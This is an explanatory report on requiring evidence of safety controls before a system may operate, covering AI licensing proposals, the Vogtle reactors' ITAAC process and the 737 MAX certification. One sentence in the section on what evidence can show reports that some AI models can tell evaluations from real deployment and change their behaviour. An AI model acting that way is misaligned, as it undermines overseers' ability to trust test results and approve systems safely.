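# Requiring evidence of safety controls before a system may operate

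## What it means to require evidence before a system may operate

Some systems may not start up, go on sale or reach the public until someone has shown that their safety controls exist and work. Lawyers and economists call this ex ante regulation; regulators tend to call it licensing, permissioning or pre-market approval. Governments have long applied it to nuclear reactors, aircraft and medicines, and in recent years many researchers, politicians and company heads have proposed it for artificial intelligence. The alternative is ex post regulation, in which anyone may put a system into use but faces lawsuits, fines or a recall if it causes harm.

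The United States adopted such a rule for drugs after a mass poisoning. In the summer of 1937, the chemist Harold Watkins developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against strep infections, for the S.E. Massengill company. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for the approval of advanced AI models, recounts that the company's control laboratory approved the product based on its flavour, appearance and fragrance, and 633 crates went out across the country. Nobody tested it for toxicity until doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths. It contained diethylene glycol, a deadly compound also used as antifreeze. More than 100 people had died by the time the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) retrieved the last of it. Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring firms to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

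### Attestations and gates

A control is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm, such as a shutdown valve, a test procedure or a filter that stops people from misusing a chatbot. An attestation is a statement by an accountable party that specified controls are in place or that a system meets specified criteria. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, uses a stricter definition, under which an attestation must follow from a decision that someone has demonstrated that the requirements are fulfilled. In practice, many attestations are little more than a signed form. Even under the strict definition, an attestation does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

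It matters who makes the statement. ISO/IEC distinguish three parties: the first party provides the product, the second party has a user's interest in it, as a purchaser does, and the third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. A consultant whom the provider hires and controls still counts as the first party, so an audit described as "external" can actually be self-attestation.

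A gate is a point that a system may not pass until the required evidence has been accepted. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), runs several. According to HSE's *Permissioning and licensing*, certain hazardous activities can start or continue only when the regulator gives its consent, a licence, a letter of conclusion, or its acceptance of a safety case or safety report. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Because the requirement also applies to continuing an activity, a system that has already passed a gate can still be stopped.

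Evidence about a system's safety and a requirement for permission to operate it can exist separately. AI companies publish model cards, which briefly describe what a model does and how it performed in tests, and they commission audits. Saparning (2026), an engineer whose *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes a licensing scheme, complains that such documents describe a system without settling whether anyone may run it in a given hospital or port. Regulators can also require a licence but grant it for a fee and a completed form, without asking for evidence of safety.

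### What the evidence can show

Evidence that a safety control exists, evidence that it works in tests, and evidence that it will work in use are different, and each is harder to obtain than the one before. For example, an inspector can confirm that a shutdown valve exists by comparing the drawing with the pipe, and an engineer can trip the valve on a test stand and time how fast it closes. Neither check establishes that the valve will close in eight years, when it may be half corroded and the operator on shift may have learned to ignore the alarm.

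The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes a similar distinction in its *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), under which assessors determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". A control can meet the first two criteria and fail the third. As far as anyone knows, the Massengill laboratory ran its flavour and fragrance checks properly, but those checks could not show whether the syrup was poisonous.

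One way to get evidence about future use is to test a system in its real setting. FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring*, a set of requirements for cloud services that US agencies buy, has assessors examine the controls in the system "and its environment of operation", and then calls for continuous monitoring. This narrows the gap between testing and future use, but an assessor still sees only the environment at the time of the assessment. The ISO/IEC vocabulary reflects this limit. Verification confirms the *truthfulness* of a claim about events that have occurred or results already obtained, while validation, which can apply to a claim about intended future use, confirms only its *plausibility*.

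With AI, the gap between test results and real-world performance is wide. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, which summarises their finding, attributes this to inflated test results and test environments that differ from the real world. Unlike a valve, some models can also now distinguish an evaluation from real deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, according to the report's press release (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

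### Reasons for asking first

The most obvious reason is that some harm is irreversible. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, argue that certain wrongs are too serious for compensation afterwards. They add a less obvious point, which is that late prohibition does damage of its own. When Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT in 2023, many users had come to depend on them and suffered distress. Malgieri and Pasquale think the Italian decisions were warranted; their complaint is that by then either choice hurt somebody. Theft is a harder case still. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, fit in what amounts to one computer file, and *Certified Safe* points out that a thief who copies them is in the same position as someone who had trained the model. There is no recall for that.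 (A hiring program that ranks applicants badly is different, since the company can switch it off and reconsider the applicants, so this argument is much weaker for some systems than for others.)

The maker of a product usually knows more about it than any official does. If the product needs approval before sale, the maker has to supply that information, whereas once it is on sale officials have to look for it themselves. Connor Dunlop, in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?*, described the approval point as a moment "before risk proliferates" when regulators get access to valuable information, and credited it with building the FDA's expertise over time. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) goes further, drawing on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski to argue that approval requirements also create new knowledge, since nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave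 companies a reason to find out.

Officials' limited knowledge of a risk can also count against a gate, because they may set the wrong standard or misread what the applicant submits. This limited knowledge is a reason for a gate only if the applicant can produce what officials don't know and the reviewer can understand it.

A regulator also has the most leverage before launch. A company with a finished product loses sales every day it waits for approval, and the regulator only has to withhold that approval. After launch, the regulator has to take action, often in court, against a firm with revenue and loyal customers. The AI Now Institute found that the FDA's ability to act drops significantly once a drug is on the market, despite the agency's surveillance and recall powers. Fines are a poor substitute for withholding approval if, as Malgieri and Pasquale say, firms treat them as a cost of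 doing business.

The remaining reason to require evidence is that it keeps a system from operating when nobody knows whether it is safe. The developer must show that the system is safe before running it, whereas otherwise a regulator would have to show that it is dangerous in order to stop it. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) bases a proposal for advanced AI on this shift in the burden of proof. Regulators would name categories of risk and set a threshold for each, and developers would have to present a case that their activities keep the risk below it. The paper's illustrative thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The evidence could come from the model's outputs, its internal workings, how the developer trained it, and the company's practices, including information security, safety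 culture and emergency readiness. A lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. The paper quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, whose earlier flights had survived erosion in the booster seals. Feynman wrote that this was no guarantee for the next flight unless someone completely understood the problem.

The argument for requiring evidence is strong on who should bear the burden of proof but less convincing on whether anyone can meet it. Where a test can be repeated, showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 representative trials without a failure. Catastrophes can't be tested this way, so the estimate would have to rest on reasoning about mechanisms. Wasil and colleagues themselves wrote in 2024 that research into model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. A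 regulator who applied such a threshold literally might approve nothing, while one who quietly relaxed it would be relying on ordinary judgement despite the precise-looking figure.

### What it costs, and what else might work

Requiring evidence before a system may operate delays good systems along with bad ones, and reviewers will hold back some safe systems by mistake. The people harmed by such delays are harder to identify than those injured by an approved drug, because people who would have recovered on a drug still under review mostly never find out. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a critic's newsletter essay, contends that delaying a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease, since the model might speed up progress across the whole economy. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should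 keep AI free from bureaucratic control* makes the same comparison with medicines. Both are opinion pieces, and neither measures the harm from delay. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, includes a more specific objection from public comments, that a licence requirement could delay corrections to products already in use. If every software patch needed approval, products would keep running with known faults during the review.

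Another group of commenters told NTIA that mandatory licensing would build a "regulatory moat" around large companies, which, unlike startups, can afford lawyers and a long wait. This objection is hard to dismiss as special pleading because even the AI Now Institute, which is sympathetic to checks before launch, concedes that the FDA is a clear example of regulatory hurdles hindering competition. The usual reply is to require licenses in only a few cases. Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, would license only the highest-risk AI activities, and only where other approaches look inadequate.

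What are the other approaches? One is liability: let people build what they like and make them pay for the harm. For felling a tree in one's own garden this is plainly better than a permit office. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that decide the matter:

- whether the private party or the public authority knows more about the risk;
- whether the party at fault could pay for the full harm;
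- whether anyone would actually sue;
- what each system costs to administer.

A firm with 1 billion in assets has no financial reason to plan for the difference between a 1 billion accident and a 50 billion one. If the harm is spread over millions of people, or its cause is hard to trace, those harmed may never sue.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that liability can lead firms to choose the wrong level of precaution even when every victim sues and every firm can pay. In their model a firm chooses a level of precaution x. Precaution costs C(x), the expected cost of accidents is A(x), and R(x) is the probability that a court will later judge x too low and make the firm pay. The socially best level of precaution minimises C(x) + A(x), but the firm minimises C(x) + A(x)R(x). Since R(x) is below 1, the firm expects to bear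 only part of the harm, which gives it a reason to take too little precaution. Yet extra precaution also lowers R(x), which saves the firm money and can lead it to take too much. Which effect is larger depends on how uncertain the legal standard is and on what precaution costs. A safety standard fixed in advance can correct the error, but Kolstad and colleagues reach a conclusion they call startling, that where liability also applies, the efficient standard is lower than it would be on its own, and so below the ideal level of safety.

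Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) finds that combining advance rules with liability generally works better than using either alone, because officials lack knowledge and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter firms enough. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that advance rules can also encourage business. In its account, courts make mistakes, and the risk of unpredictable lawsuits keeps firms from useful activity. A standard that reduces or removes liability for firms that comply can bring them back. This only works if complying with the standard actually makes firms safer, since otherwise they can gain protection from lawsuits just by completing paperwork.

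Monitoring after launch, the other main alternative, provides evidence of how controls perform in actual use, which no test can. But it often reveals problems only after they have caused harm, when the regulator has less leverage. A country can both require approval before launch and monitor afterward, but the two draw on the same inspectors and budget, and regulators may be tempted to stop monitoring a system once they have approved it.

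### Six design choices

Gates for reactors and gates for chatbots have little in common technically. They still differ from one another along the same few lines.

- **What triggers the gate?** It may be start-up, sale, public release or something earlier. Anderljung and colleagues note that a gate at deployment alone could come too late for frontier models, because someone might steal or leak a model beforehand, or the developer might only ever use it in-house. The trigger also needs a boundary. *Certified Safe* proposes a threshold of computing power used in training, and lists the possibility that this will sort models badly among its main difficulties.
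- **Who attests?** This can be the maker, the buyer or an outside body, and it may or may not be a named person who answers for a false statement.
- **Who checks, and who pays them?** Sometimes nobody checks. Sometimes the regulator delegates the work to employees of the company under review. Company fees fund FDA reviews, which keeps them adequately staffed, but the agency must also regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay, and the AI Now Institute regards this as a significant weakening of its power. Field tests of pollution auditors have since shown how much an auditor's findings can depend on who pays.
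- **What counts as a pass?** An acceptance criterion is a result, fixed in advance, that a test or inspection must show. Saparning would require a minimum score on every dimension, so that excellent record-keeping could not make up for a poor shutdown mechanism. A safety case leaves more to the reviewer's judgement, which went badly wrong with Britain's Nimrod military aircraft. If documents alone are enough for a pass, the likely result is checklist compliance, meaning that a firm satisfies the form of the requirement and misses its purpose.
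- **What happens on failure?** The regulator may refuse, approve with conditions, or later suspend or revoke. It matters just as much what happens if nobody decides. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, so delay worked in the applicant's favour; amendments in 1962 extended the period to 180 days and added trials of effectiveness.
- **What change reopens the question?** An approved aircraft design can stay fixed for years. An online service may change every week, and FedRAMP therefore directs providers to separate rules on notifying significant changes. If the trigger for a new review is too sensitive, repairs stall; if it is too loose, the approval soon refers to a system that no longer exists.

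### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the check. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose 100 systems come up for approval and 10 of them are unsafe. Reviewers wrongly hold 5% of the 90 safe systems, or 4.5 on average, and approve the other 85.5. If they catch 80% of the unsafe systems, they approve the remaining 2, and about 2.3% of the 87.5 approved systems are unsafe. If they catch only 20%, they approve 8 unsafe systems, and about 8.6% of the 93.5 approved systems are unsafe. Without any review, the share would be 10%. Approval by reviewers who catch only 20% is therefore almost no evidence of safety. At a catch rate of 5% it would be no evidence at all, because reviewers would hold safe and unsafe systems at the same rate. At the 20% catch rate, 4.5 of the 6.5 systems held are safe, so most of the firms that complain of a wrongful refusal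 are right.

In this example, each unsafe system in use costs 1,000, each wrongful hold costs 100 and each review costs 10. Monitoring after launch is free and halves the harm.

| Arrangement | Harm in use | Wrongful holds | Reviews | Average cost per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, no monitoring | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Monitoring only | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Weak gate only | 8,000 | 450 | 1,000 | 94.5 |
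| Weak gate and monitoring | 4,000 | 450 | 1,000 | 54.5 |
| Strong gate only | 2,000 | 450 | 1,000 | 34.5 |
| Strong gate and monitoring | 1,000 | 450 | 1,000 | 24.5 |

The weak gate is slightly better than doing nothing. But if officials introduce it and let monitoring lapse, the average cost rises from 50 to 94.5. With these numbers, replacing monitoring with a gate would be worthwhile only if reviewers caught more than 64.5% of unsafe systems, and adding a gate to continued monitoring would be worthwhile only if they caught more than 29%.

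Larger harms change part of this. If an unsafe system costs 10,000 instead of 1,000, monitoring alone costs 500 per system and adding the weak gate lowers that to 414.5, so even poor reviewers are worth having. Replacing monitoring with the weak gate is still a mistake, because the gate alone costs 814.5. If monitoring cannot reduce the harm at all, because the first failure is catastrophic, then a gate displaces no useful monitoring, and almost any real ability to catch unsafe systems is worth paying for.

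In practice, nobody directly observes the catch rate, the share of unsafe systems that a review stops. A regulator knows which systems it held back, but it learns which approved systems were unsafe only when they fail, unless someone deliberately submits systems with known defects or a second team repeats the first team's checks.

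## Nuclear power and the tests required before fuel loading at Vogtle

Units 3 and 4 of Plant Vogtle, near Waynesboro, Georgia, were the first American reactors to start up under a combined licence, a single permission to build and run a nuclear plant that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues before the main construction begins. Under the older procedure, which still exists, a utility gets a construction permit first and applies for an operating licence later, when it has already spent much of the money and any new demand from the regulator is expensive to meet. A combined licence settles most of the arguments at the start, but the operator still may not load fuel until the NRC finds that the finished plant meets every acceptance criterion in the licence.

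The entries on that list are called "inspections, tests, analyses, and acceptance criteria", or ITAAC. According to the NRC's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2022), section 185b of the Atomic Energy Act requires the Commission to write into each combined licence the checks that the operator must perform, and criteria "necessary and sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that the operator has built the plant, and will run it, as the licence and the law require.

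Southern Nuclear, which operates Vogtle, received its combined licences in 2012. Unit 3's licence originally listed 875 inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC), according to the NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document*, which explains why the agency's staff approved the plant. Of these, 819 came with the reactor design, Westinghouse's AP1000, and 56 concerned the site. During construction, the NRC allowed Southern Nuclear to remove duplicates and merge entries, which left 398. The lower number is therefore not good evidence that the checks became easier.

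### One criterion from start to finish

Every ITAAC begins with a design commitment. For index number 802 in Unit 3's licence, the commitment is to keep each division's safety-related electrical cables (Class 1E cables) physically apart from those of other divisions and from ordinary cables. The plant has four divisions of Class 1E equipment so that a fire or short circuit in one leaves the others working, but one fault can disable two divisions if their cables run side by side.

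The licence then prescribes a check and the result it must produce. For index 802, the check is an inspection of the finished raceways, the trays and conduits that carry the cables, in part of the auxiliary building. Raceways must be at least 5 feet apart vertically and 3 feet horizontally, or fit one of six exceptions. For example, where they hold only instrument, control and smaller low-voltage power cables, 12 inches vertically and 6 inches horizontally are enough, and two enclosed raceways need only 1 inch between them. An inspector can check all this with a tape measure. Because the licence already set the distances, nobody had to decide how much separation was adequate in 2022, when the building was finished and the owner was impatient.

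Southern Nuclear inspected the raceways and then attested in a closure notice that they met the criteria. The notice, *ITAAC Closure Notification on Completion of ITAAC 3.3.00.07d.ii.c* (Coleman, 2022), is a letter of 17 June to the NRC from the company's regulatory affairs director. It describes inspections during installation and again in each room once the raceways there were complete. It contains no measurements but refers to a cable separation report that NRC inspectors could ask to see.

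Other closure notices are more informative because they include measurements that show by how much the plant passed. *ITAAC Closure Notification on Completion of ITAAC 2.2.03.09a.ii* (Yox, 2019) covers the insulation around the reactor vessel, which must let water in and steam out if the vessel needs cooling from outside during a severe accident. The steam outlets had a combined area of 12.59 square feet, above the minimum of 12, and the water inlets had 8.96 square feet, above the minimum of 6.

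NRC staff reviewed every closure notice. They compared its wording with the licence, checked that the company had performed each required activity, and looked for a method that someone else could repeat. They rejected notices with too little information, such as a bare statement that the work was complete. Inspectors, not these reviewers, looked at the cables themselves, and they covered only a sample. The NRC targeted about 37% of Unit 3's ITAAC for inspection, chosen partly by ranking how much assurance inspecting each one would provide. In one set of inspections, NRC staff walked through three rooms of the containment building to check raceway separation, colour codes and how full the cable trays were.

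For the ITAAC outside the sample, the regulator relied on the company's account and any confidence in the company's methods it had gained from other inspections. The public had a smaller role. Southern Nuclear had to submit a plan for completing any ITAAC still open 225 days before the planned fuel load, and people who might request a hearing could examine that plan.

The last stage is the finding, named after the regulation that requires it, 10 CFR 52.103(g). Southern Nuclear declared all 398 of Unit 3's ITAAC complete on 29 July 2022, and NRC staff made the finding on 3 August. The Commission had delegated the decision to them in 2013. Unit 4 had 364 ITAAC. Georgia Power, the plant's largest owner, published the announcement *All ITAACs have been submitted for Vogtle Unit 4* (2023) on 21 July 2023, and the NRC's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant,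 Unit 4* (2023) dates the finding to 28 July.

### If later work undoes a result

Southern Nuclear closed some ITAAC years before it loaded fuel, and construction continued afterward. A mechanic might replace part of a pump that had passed its test, or an electrician might run a new cable too close to an old one. If new information materially alters the basis for a closure notice, the company must send the NRC another notice showing that the plant still meets the acceptance criterion.

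The NRC lists five thresholds for this duty: a material error or omission in the original notice, a significantly different method of checking the repaired item, an engineering change that affects whether the criterion holds, additional items to verify, and any other work that alters the grounds for closure. Routine repairs do not meet them. When a threshold is met, the company may have to repeat the test, verify the result in another way or ask for a change to the licence. Southern Nuclear sent such notices for three of Unit 3's ITAAC. An inspector stationed at the site also read the company's internal problem reports every day, so the NRC did not rely entirely on these notices.

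The protection provided by the inspections, tests, analyses, and acceptance criteria (ITAAC) ends once the plant is allowed to operate. In *Finding That All Acceptance Criteria Are Met*, the letter permitting Southern Nuclear to operate Unit 3, Bowman (2022) told the company that the ITAAC "no longer constitute regulatory requirements". From that day, the licence's technical specifications, which set operating limits, and separate rules on modifying the plant replaced them.

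### The cable defects of 2020 and 2021

Cable separation severely tested the process because Unit 3's builders made widespread errors. Southern Nuclear's staff filed 57 reports about it in November and December 2020, and the company issued a stop-work order in March 2021. The NRC sent a special inspection team that June. By November, it had counted about 600 places, in 22 systems, where safety-related cables lacked the required separation from ordinary ones, according to its final ruling, *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2021). Many supports meant to hold the raceways in an earthquake were also defective.

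The builders' quality control had failed. In 26 work packages, inspectors had reviewed the finished installation without noticing the defects. When they did notice problems, they often treated them as work in progress and had them fixed without a formal report, so nobody saw the pattern. The NRC's special inspection report, *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2021), quotes the company as describing a construction culture in which "standards were not being followed or enforced". In December 2020, Southern Nuclear's quality assurance department had said its top concern was ordinary equipment being installed too close to safety equipment, but it did not issue a formal finding until March 2021.

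Southern Nuclear found most of the raceway problem itself by walking through the plant from November 2020 onwards. NRC inspectors found another part of it in April 2021, in 16 switchgear cabinets serving the reactor trip system and the coolant pumps, where cables were less than an inch apart. The company had not initially recorded any need to search inside cabinets, and it began a wider check of them only in July.

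Southern Nuclear and the NRC also disagreed about how serious the problems were. The NRC grades its findings green, white, yellow or red, in rising order of significance. Southern Nuclear submitted a risk calculation to show that the cabinet defects deserved a green. The NRC agreed that its starting point of yellow was probably too high, since the cables had not failed and would cause trouble only if a fault occurred. But it considered the data on cable failures too uncertain for a green, and settled on white, meaning low to moderate safety significance, for both the cabinets and the company's failure to find and correct the raceway defects promptly. In a statement reported by Utility Dive (2021), the NRC said that the conditions, if uncorrected, would prevent the plant from operating within the regulations.

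The ITAAC were only partly responsible for the defects being caught before fuel loading. People found the bad cables by looking at them, under general quality assurance rules that apply to all nuclear construction, more than a year before the closure notice for index 802 was written. A review of paperwork alone would probably have missed them, because the quality control records for those 26 packages looked fine. The ITAAC added a deadline that the company could not negotiate away. The NRC reminded Southern Nuclear that it had to resolve any separation problem affecting an ITAAC before the 103(g) finding. To satisfy the criteria, the company was also planning a final inspection of raceways in every room of the containment and auxiliary buildings, which might have exposed many of the same defects later.

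The NRC closed both white findings in March 2022, after checking the company's corrective actions. The closure notice for index 802 followed twelve weeks later. Coleman reported that a review had found "no relevant ITAAC findings". That is consistent with the NRC's records, which list both white findings as construction findings not attached to any particular ITAAC. Of the 121 findings the agency made at Unit 3, it attached 64 to specific ITAAC and graded all of those green. But the notice omits the 600 discrepancies, so anyone who relied on it alone would not have known how much rework the cables had needed.

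### Cost and delay

Units 3 and 4 were originally due to operate by 2016 and 2017, according to ENR's *NRC Cites Vogtle Safety Violations as Georgia Power Projects Construction Delays*. They entered service on 31 July 2023 and 29 April 2024, and Wikipedia's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant* puts their cost at $36.8 billion. Waiting for the NRC's finding accounts for almost none of the delay or cost. The NRC made its finding for Unit 3 five days after the company declared its ITAAC complete, and fuel loading, start-up tests and repairs then took nearly another year.

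The burden of meeting the requirements before fuel loading is harder to measure. Southern Nuclear had to document each ITAAC and make the evidence available to inspectors. Because the design and criteria were fixed so early, the company also had to go back to the regulator when plans changed, and by July 2022 Unit 3's licence was on its 188th amendment. Georgia Power's *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step* (2022) warns investors that ITAAC paperwork could affect the schedule. It lists labour productivity, contractors, faulty equipment, design problems and the pandemic in the same warning, and does not estimate how much any of them contributed. The project also suffered a major setback in March 2017, when Westinghouse, its designer and lead contractor, filed for bankruptcy.

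The cable repairs show why it is hard to divide the project's costs between regulation and poor construction. Officials told S&P Global (2021) that workers had spent thousands of hours correcting the errors and that the schedule had slipped by several months. It seems fairer to attribute most of the cost to poor construction, because the separation standard was in the design from the beginning and installing the cables correctly the first time would have avoided the rework. An opponent of the rules could still attribute those hours to regulation, since nobody would have moved the cables without the standard.

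Critics of the licensing system also object to how few reactors have opened. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* notes that only two reactors began operating in nearly 40 years under the previous process. That is a dismal record, but it doesn't separate the effect of licensing from the price of building reactors. Vogtle's experience suggests that the price would have deterred most utilities under any rules.

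### What the criteria cannot show

The ITAAC test whether the plant matches its licence, and they take the approved design as given. For example, inspectors confirmed that the steam outlets in the reactor vessel insulation were larger than 12 square feet, but they relied on a design analysis the NRC had accepted years earlier for whether that is enough to cool the vessel in a severe accident. If that analysis contained a mistake, the plant could pass the inspection and the cooling could still fail. Fixing the criteria years in advance protects the company from shifting demands, but it also means the criteria are not updated with what engineers learn in the meantime unless someone reopens the licence.

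The tests also do not cover everything that must be right when the operator loads fuel. In *Finding in Accordance with 10 CFR 52.103(g)*, a memo to the commissioners, Veil (2022), the head of the NRC's reactor office, noted that the operator must also comply with the technical specifications and the licence conditions, and that the NRC does not verify compliance with either when it makes the finding.

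Some evidence requires a reactor with fuel in it, so it cannot be collected before the plant has permission to operate. Georgia Power planned several months of start-up tests after the finding, in which operators would run the cooling and steam systems together at full temperature and pressure, start the first chain reaction and raise the power in stages. These were the first tests of the whole plant as a working reactor, and NRC inspectors were still on site.

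### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

Congress and the White House have since pressed the NRC to license reactors faster. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), the ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the agency to make its reviews more efficient, and President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 called for a wholesale review of its regulations, including a process for licensing small reactors in large numbers. One result is Part 53, an optional licensing framework for a wider range of reactor technologies, which took effect on 29 April 2026 according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The Atomic Energy Act requires the finding before operation for combined licences, so the NRC cannot abolish it by rewriting its own rules.

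The biggest change to the evidence itself concerns the design. Developers of new kinds of reactor previously had to show that their safety features work through either analysis backed by tests and experience or trials of a prototype. In October 2026 the NRC also allowed them to draw on the Department of Energy's or the Department of War's earlier authorisation of a demonstration reactor. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), which carries the agency's announcement, adds that applicants must still show compliance with NRC requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. This could improve the evidence, since running a reactor may reveal problems that calculations miss. How much it improves will depend on how closely the commercial plant resembles the demonstration, and on whether NRC staff examine the other department's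 conclusions or simply adopt them. The ITAAC won't correct a mistake made at this stage, for the reason the steam outlets illustrate.

Another October rule speeds up hearings in which members of the public contest a licence. The NRC aims to finish most of them in about a year and the simplest in roughly six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will now begin while the staff are still doing their technical review. The licensing standards stay the same, but objectors may have to argue their case before they can read the staff's conclusions.

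A larger revision may follow. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported in July on a 553-page proposal whose subjects, according to POWER Magazine, include construction, design changes and quality assurance. The NRC cited Southern Nuclear under its quality assurance rules for both white cable findings, so changes to those rules could affect which defects are found at the next plant even if the ITAAC stay the same.

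## Aviation and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Companies build so few reactors that a regulator can check each one against criteria fixed in its licence. Boeing builds dozens of 737s a month, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves them in two steps. A type certificate approves the design, after which the company may build any number of copies. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate before the company can deliver it, according to Airways. Inspecting each aircraft can reveal a badly fitted part, but a flaw in the approved design will be in every copy.

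The FAA certified the first 737 MAX model in March 2017. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. Boeing had based its safety analysis of MCAS on an earlier version of the software than the one the FAA certified.

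### Approving a changed aircraft

In June 2012 Boeing applied to amend the type certificate of the 737, a design the FAA first approved in 1967, instead of applying for a new one. Under the Changed Product Rule, the company had to show that the parts it changed, and any parts those changes affected, met the applicable standards. It did not have to reassess the rest, which avoids repeating much of the work on parts that have been in service for decades.

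The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule. But the rule covered only parts affected by a change, and left out existing parts that could affect the change itself. On the MAX, one bad reading from an angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the fuselage that measures the angle at which air meets the wing, could cause MCAS to move the tail. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so the rule did not require anyone to review them again.

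### Company engineers who act for the FAA

US law lets the FAA delegate the testing and inspection needed for a certificate to qualified private persons. At Boeing, a unit of about 1,500 people does this work under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing proposes certification plans describing how it will show that the design meets each rule. The FAA decides which findings it will make itself and which it will delegate. For a delegated finding, a Boeing engineer acting for the FAA examines the company's evidence and decides whether the design complies.

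In 2019 the FAA office that supervised Boeing's unit had 45 people, of whom 24 were engineers. They had to audit the unit and also make the findings the FAA had not delegated, with two technical staff assigned to each Boeing aircraft programme. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans at first and more as the project went on. It initially kept responsibility for the system safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated that to Boeing's unit too.

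### The hazard assessment

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position. Without correction, its handling in tight, high-speed turns might not have met FAA rules. MCAS corrected this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilot. Boeing's engineers did not regard the system as new, partly because the company already used a version of it on a military tanker.

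In a hazard assessment, engineers rate how bad the effects of a function's failure would be, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be. Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as minor, which allowed a probability of 1 in 1,000, and rated another MCAS failure as hazardous, which allowed only 1 in 10 million. To meet the stricter limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by a 1 in 1,000 probability that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres in which it can fly. The system itself could then fail as often as 1 time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷). The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and was not intended for calculations like this one.

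The assessment also relied on pilots to correct a false activation, and Boeing assumed they would respond within 4 seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser only a little over 1 degree by then, which a pilot should be able to overcome. The 4 seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights, which allows 1 second to recognise a fault and 3 to react. Unlike an airline pilot on a routine flight, a test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to respond. The international reviewers could find no study to support the guidance, and traced the 3 seconds back to the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer response times, even for events the pilots expected.

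Boeing kept its assumption that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within 4 seconds, despite contrary evidence from its own testing. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator session in November 2012 in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

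MCAS also took readings from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and did not compare the two, so it could not detect that one was wrong. Boeing analysed only the worst combination of sensor failures, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. That combination was already catastrophic before MCAS existed, so Boeing saw no need to update the analysis when it added the software. As a result, nobody studied how an aircraft with MCAS would respond to a false reading from a single sensor, the fault that occurred in both crashes.

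### The redesign of March 2016

During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed, where it could move the stabiliser further. One of them, the chief project engineer Michael Teal, later told the House Transportation Committee that he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to react.

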